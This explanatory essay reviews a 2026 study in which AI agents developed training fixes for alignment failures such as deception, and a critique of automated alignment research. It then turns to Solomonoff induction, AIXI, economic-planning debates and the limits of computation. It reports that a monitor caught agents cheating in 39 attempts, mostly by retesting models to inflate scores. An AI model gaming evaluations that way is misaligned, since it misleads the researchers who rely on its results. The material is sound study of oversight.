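Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes questions both with and without clear scores. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, dealt with questions that have clear scores. It covered ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48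 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small language models and shared the results.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. If a model is honest in 60% of test cases and a training method raises this to 90%, it has closed three-quarters of the gap. The agents improved every model, and their best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average, while the methods of six human researchers closed 20%.

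Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to work on them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good a method is.

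The agents mostly applied known ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a single published technique. When Chen and colleagues forced the agents to be more original, the new methods scored at least as well on the main tests. But in a broader behavioural test, one new method did much better than the standard approach and another did worse.

Even here, the checkers weren't perfect. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but with only 200 or 300 test questions per ability, they could miss a ten-point drop. All ten final models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had retested the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

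In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that success on such tasks is weak evidence about the questions that matter most. They are concerned with how developers could tell whether a more powerful AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can safely test this by giving the AI a chance to cause a disaster, so researchers have to use indirect tests and judge how much the results mean. People are often bad at such judgements, and agents that learn from human approval will make the errors that people are least likely to notice.

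Adding more evidence may not help if it all has the same weakness. Suppose ten studies find an AI safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If they're independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that they're all misleading is at least 5%, and a thousand more studies based on that assumption won't bring it below 5%. AI agents that share the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes, but in AI safety a mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices.

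Optimists reply that agents could learn good research habits on problems with clear answers and apply them to the rest. This may work, as people often carry skills from one field to another, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure directly whether it has. Optimists also suggest dividing a vague question into parts that people can judge, or having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. These methods might catch errors in individual arguments, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they solve the problem of shared assumptions. Finally, optimists argue that human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss, so AI should be compared with them and not with perfection. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find.

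Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose what to measure and leave the search for methods to AI. They accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents can't work on a failure nobody has built a test for. Under this division of labour, computing power replaces much of people's experimental work, but they still have to decide what a safe system would look like and how to recognise one.

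Researchers could learn more by planting flaws in alignment studies and counting how many the agents find. If agents trained only on measurable tasks also got better at finding these flaws, that would support the optimists. However, people can only plant flaws they already understand, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about flaws nobody has thought of.

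## What would unlimited computing power leave unsolved?

When a program fails at a hard question, it may need more computing power, or it may lack something that computation can't supply. One way to tell is to ask which questions would remain unsolved with unlimited computing power. For forecasting, mathematicians have worked out what an ideal program would do. For social problems, the best-developed case is economic planning, because economists have argued for about a century over whether anyone could calculate what a whole country should produce.

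### The best possible forecaster

In the early 1960s, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict any series of data. Solomonoff induction represents the data as a string of zeros and ones and considers every computer program that might have produced it. Each program gets a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The method discards programs that contradict the data, and its forecast is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

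Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has 2^3 = 8 times the weight. If it predicts that the next bit will be 1 and the longer one predicts 0, the forecast is an 8-in-9 chance of a 1, or about 89%. If a 0 arrives, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one makes all further forecasts. In fact, infinitely many programs fit any finite record, including absurd ones that match the data so far and then do something completely different. The weighting favours shorter programs but doesn't rule out longer ones that fit the data.

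Solomonoff later proved a limit on the method's errors. If p is the true probability that the next bit is 1, and m is the forecast, then

expected sum of (m − p)² over all forecasts ≤ ½ × K × ln 2,

where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a source with a K of 1,000, the total can't exceed about 347, even if the forecasts go on for ever. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the forecasts can be that far off at most about 35,000 times.

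The bound holds because the mixture includes the true source, with a weight of about 2^(−K). The mixture therefore gives the whole record at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source gives it. Each bad forecast lowers the ratio between these two probabilities, and the ratio can't fall below 2^(−K), so the errors must shrink toward zero.

This is a remarkable guarantee for a method that starts without knowing the laws of nature, which Laplace's demon had to know in advance. But the guarantee limits only how far the forecast can be from the true probability, so the irreducible error remains.

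The method also needs data. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so a forecaster with a short record may still be making its 35,000 mistakes.

Someone also has to choose the programming language, or reference machine, used to measure the programs' lengths. Suppose explanation A takes 20 bits and explanation B takes 30 in one language, and the reverse in another. Before any data arrive, the first language makes A 1,024 times as likely as B, and the second does the reverse. If the chosen language favours the wrong explanation, it takes ten observations that each favour the right one two to one just to bring the odds back to even. A weather forecaster can get these in ten days, but someone judging pension reforms may wait decades for the first.

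Finally, the bound applies only if the true source is computable, and no program can carry out Solomonoff induction. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a second program that runs the first and always prints the bit to which it gives the lower probability. The second program is a computable source, so by the bound the forecasts should soon become accurate. But they would be wrong every time, so the first program can't exist.

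A computer can approach the ideal forecaster by running more programs for longer. But some programs run for a very long time without printing the next bit, and no general method can tell whether they ever will. So nobody would know how close the approximation was, however many operations it used. The guarantee can also fail when people respond to the forecasts. If drivers always take the road that the ideal forecaster expects to be quieter, the traffic depends on something no program can compute.

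### A perfect forecaster needs a goal

A forecast doesn't say what to do. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing actions and called the result AIXI. It considers every computable world that fits its experience so far and values a plan by

sum over all worlds of 2^(−L) × total reward from the plan in that world.

It then takes the first step of the plan with the highest value, observes what happens, and calculates again.

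AIXI receives its reward as a number from outside, along with its observations, and someone has to decide what to reward. Two copies of AIXI, one rewarded for shorter commutes and the other for lower rents, would make identical predictions about a city but might recommend opposite plans. Someone also has to choose how far into the future the rewards count.

The choice of reference machine matters more here than in pure forecasting, because a program that acts partly determines which data it will see. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI do nothing forever. This happens if the machine gives a lot of weight to a world in which doing anything else ends all reward. AIXI then never tries another action, so it never learns that this is false.

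### The planner's arithmetic

In the 1930s the economists Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that a socialist planner would have to solve thousands of equations at once, which nobody could do in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the solution by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left over. In an essay published in 1967, he wrote that planners could now put the equations into a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He saw the market as an old-fashioned computing device, slow and prone to oscillation, though he accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer.

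Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how large the calculation would be. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, started from linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for planning production. The planner chooses the quantities y of all goods to

maximise v · y, subject to Cy ≤ x.

Here v lists the value of each good, C shows how much of each resource each good uses, and x lists the resources available. With the best guaranteed methods, the work grows roughly as the 3.5th power of the number of goods. Multiplying the number of goods by 1,000 therefore multiplies the work by 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion.

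By one count, the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With 1,000 locations, planners would have to choose 12 billion quantities. Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second. It would then need 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years, to plan 12 billion.

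Accepting a less accurate plan saves little work, because the work depends on the logarithm of the accuracy. Tolerating an error of 1% instead of 0.1% reduces the work by only a third. Planners could calculate prices and leave the rest to firms, but with known methods that takes just as much work. Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway even if the plane is nearly empty, and no general method handles such costs efficiently.

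A government could greatly shorten the thousand years needed on a desktop by using a supercomputer, as readers immediately pointed out. Today's largest are about ten million times as fast as the desktop one reader had in mind, so they would finish in under an hour if the work divided perfectly between processors. Shalizi (2012) replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that it probably doesn't divide well, because the parts of an economy compete for the same labour and materials. The time also depends heavily on how much detail the planners want. If they distinguish a million combinations of time and place instead of a thousand locations, even a perfectly efficient supercomputer would need about three million years.

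### Adding up and choosing

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have long argued that computers make planning feasible. For the calculations, Cockshott and Cottrell (1997) rely on a method from Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. In a comment on *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Cockshott called the 3.5th power a serious error. Real economies are sparse, meaning that most goods need only a few direct inputs. A coat needs cloth, thread and buttons, but no cement. Approximate answers are also good enough. With N goods and k rounds of approximation, each of which roughly halves the error, the work grows only as

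k × N × log N.

For 12 billion goods and 20 rounds, that is about eight trillion steps, which a desktop could do in minutes.

Shalizi replied that this method solves a much easier problem. It takes a finished list of what to produce, with one fixed recipe for each good, and adds up the inputs. If the list includes 1,000 coats, each coat takes three metres of cloth, and each metre takes half a kilogram of wool, the planners need 1,500 kilograms of wool. But they also have to decide whether to make fewer coats and more blankets, and whether to use wool or polyester. The best choice depends on what else people could do with the wool. Adding up the inputs is one step in the search for a good plan, and planners have to repeat it many times.

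Shalizi is right about the difference, though sparseness may still help more than his formula implies. Researchers at Google have since built PDLP, a program that solves the full linear-programming problem by making many passes over a sparse table, each of which takes little computation. Some problems need a very large number of passes, and nobody knows how many a complete national plan would need.

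A later dispute shows how much computing time can depend on the method. In 2013 the economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the world's 500 fastest computers would need 10^19 years to work out how to distribute 80,000 goods among six billion people so as to maximise their total satisfaction. Cottrell (2021) objected in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning* that Engelhardt had picked an unsuitable method. Cottrell's program repeatedly moves each good from people who would gain less than average from a little more of it to people who would gain more. It took about a minute on a desktop for 10,000 goods and 10,000 people.

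From this, Cottrell estimated that a supercomputer could solve the full problem in about five minutes. That is a bold extrapolation from a test five million times smaller. If it holds, the better method cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 10^24, and no increase in computing power has come close to that. But Cottrell didn't recommend doing this calculation. It assumes that planners know how much every person values every good, which he called absurd, since people don't fully know this even about themselves. He noted that almost all socialist theorists have wanted some kind of market for consumer goods.

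### What the planner doesn't know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a planner's main difficulty is obtaining facts scattered among millions of people, not doing the calculations. A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows of a machine that is idle this week. Such facts soon go out of date, and statistics leave them out by lumping together things that differ in place and quality.

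Prices let people use each other's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and people all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine.

Planners can now collect far more of these facts than they could in 1945. Barcodes record sales as they happen, and sensors could report every idle machine. In a 2025 paper, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued that AI weakens Hayek's case further, because it can turn know-how that used to stay in people's heads into data a central office can use.

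But people can have good reasons to hide what they know. Soviet factories understated what they could produce so that planners would set them easier targets. The economist Barkley Rosser claimed in a comment on Shalizi's essay that Soviet planners had to take figures for whole sectors from the CIA because they couldn't get accurate ones from their own ministries. His claim would be hard to verify, but nobody disputes that false reporting was common.

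Unlimited computing power can't solve this problem completely, even for a single sale. Suppose a machine is worth somewhere between $0 and $100 to its owner and to a possible buyer, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own figure. The buyer gains by understating their figure, and the owner by overstating theirs. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rules can make every worthwhile sale happen if both sides are free to refuse and nobody subsidises the deal. In this example, under the best possible rules, the machine is sold only if it is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the owner, which loses about 16% of the possible gains from trade. The theorem applies to markets as well as planners, so market prices can't be relied on to reveal everything either.

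Some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people compete. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002, translated from a 1968 lecture) compares a market to a sporting contest, which would be pointless if everyone knew the winner beforehand. Much of a person's skill is in spotting opportunities when prices draw attention to them, and she couldn't list such skills for a government office. Before the iPad went on sale, no database showed how many people would buy one, and most of the buyers couldn't have said whether they would.

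Hayek admitted that this part of the argument is hard to test. Where competition is useful, nobody knows the facts in advance, so nobody can measure how many it finds. He could only point out that societies with competition seem to have done better. He also conceded that a computer could outdo the market if it had all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire. A planner could try to get some of that knowledge through experiments, as companies do when they test new products in a few shops. Each experiment would still take time and resources, even if computing power for the analysis were unlimited.

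### Who chooses the goal?

Planners with all the facts and unlimited computing power would still have to fill in v, the list of values. Say a town can build 100 flats, 10 clinics, or any mixture that gives up 10 flats for each clinic. If the planners count a clinic as worth 9.9 flats, the best plan is to build only flats, but if they count it as worth 10.1, the best plan is to build only clinics. The computer can find either plan instantly, but the calculation doesn't show which number is right.

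Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions in advance, for example ten flats to every clinic, and maximising the number of such sets. Someone still has to choose the proportions. A company can aim for profit, which Shalizi thinks is part of why planning works inside companies. The planners of a whole economy can't use profit in the same way, because they set many of the prices that determine it.

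Voters could choose the goal, but their preferences may not identify a single best option. Suppose a third of them rank three plans in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Whichever plan wins, a majority would rather have a different one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings of three or more options violates at least one of a few conditions that most people find reasonable.

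Voters also couldn't read a plan with billions of entries. They could vote on summaries and leave the details to officials, but the details also involve value judgements, such as which neighbourhood gets the clinic. People may also dislike a plan they voted for once they live with it, so planners need a way to find out and change the plan.

The market gives quick feedback of this kind, but it also gives more weight to the wishes of people with more money, which is a choice of values. Shalizi therefore thinks markets work best when incomes are fairly equal. Equal incomes would largely settle how much each person's wishes count for goods like coats and towels, but not how much clean air to have or how much to leave for future generations.

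### Wicked problems

In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that most public policy problems differ in kind from problems in science and engineering. They called the scientific and engineering problems "tame". A chess problem is tame because everyone agrees on what would solve it, and a checker can confirm the solution. They called the policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky or vicious, and listed ten features of them.

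A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Poverty might result from low wages, poor schooling, bad health or discrimination, and each diagnosis implies a different remedy. To state the problem fully, a planner would already need to know what kind of solution to look for. The problem also has no definite end, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They can judge a solution as better or worse, but not as true or false. Its consequences may spread for decades.

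Rittel and Webber also thought that every attempt at a solution counts. A city can't build a motorway through a neighbourhood to see what happens and then put everything back. A simulation such as World3 can be run any number of times, but each run shows only what would happen in the model.

Critics object that the two categories are too sharply divided, because few problems have all ten features and most, including many in engineering, have some. Calling a problem wicked can also discourage people from working on the parts they could solve. Road deaths involve human behaviour, competing interests and disagreement about freedom, yet many countries have cut them greatly with seat belts, safer roads and drink-driving laws.

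The claim that planners can't experiment is also too strong. In the late 1990s Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school, starting in randomly chosen villages, and researchers found that more children stayed. The trial didn't show whether the money would have been better spent on roads or hospitals, but it let researchers answer one part of the planners' problem with very little computing power.

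### The moon and the ghetto

In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson examined the common question of why a country that could land astronauts on the moon can't fix its poorest neighbourhoods. He thought that often nobody knows how to do what people want done, and that the two common answers, that politicians lack the will and that public services are badly organised, leave this out.

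The moon landing was an enormous task, but engineers understood the physics, could test each part separately, and could tell whether it worked. Those advantages, rather than computing power, made it easier than improving teaching. The computer on the lunar module had only about four kilobytes of working memory. A teaching method that succeeds in one school often fails in the next, where the pupils, teachers and families are different, and it is hard to tell which part of the method helped.

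In 2008 Nelson and the policy researcher Daniel Sarewitz compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Most of the necessary know-how is built into a vaccine, so nearly any nurse in nearly any clinic can use it effectively. Reading programmes depend much more on the people who use them. Researchers can improve a vaccine step by step because it is a standard product with a fairly clear measure of success.

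The main objection is that some problems persist even though people know what would help. American child poverty, measured after taxes and benefits, fell to 5.2% in 2021, when the government temporarily increased its payments to parents. It rose to 12.4% in 2022, after most of the extra payments ended. The government clearly knew how to raise poor families' incomes, and the obstacle was disagreement about the cost and the effect on work. Nelson's explanation better fits outcomes that money doesn't directly buy, such as how well those families' children read.

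One could also object that know-how can grow. In 1960, engineers didn't know how to reach the moon, and they learned because the government spent heavily on the problem. Education might improve faster with a similar effort. Nelson's point about testing suggests that money would help less in education, but hardly any country has spent enough on educational research to find out.

### A computer as old as the universe

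Computing power will always be limited, and some methods reach the physical limits on surprisingly small problems. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak considered the seemingly modest task of checking whether a person's beliefs contradict each other. A truth table does this by listing every combination of true and false. Two independent statements need four lines, ten need 1,024, and n need 2^n.

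The philosopher Cherniak imagined an ideal machine that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10^23 lines a second. In 20 billion years, longer than the estimated age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10^41 lines. A truth table for 138 statements has about 3.5 × 10^41 lines, so the machine couldn't finish it in that time, and any adult has far more than 138 beliefs.

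Faster machines barely change this. Doubling the speed lets the machine check one more statement, and a millionfold increase adds 20. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the whole universe, treated as a computer, could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, enough to check fewer than 400 statements. Solomonoff induction has the same limit. In the time Cherniak allowed, his machine could run every program of up to 136 bits, or about 17 characters of text, for only one step each.

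Cherniak used the example against philosophers who assume that a rational person's beliefs are perfectly consistent. A truth table is about the slowest way to check consistency, so the example doesn't show that checking is hopeless. Modern logic programs often handle problems with thousands or millions of statements by ruling out huge numbers of combinations at once. Heule and his colleagues did this in their proof about colouring whole numbers. Such programs can still get stuck on much smaller problems that lack a helpful structure. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast in every case, but nobody has proved it.
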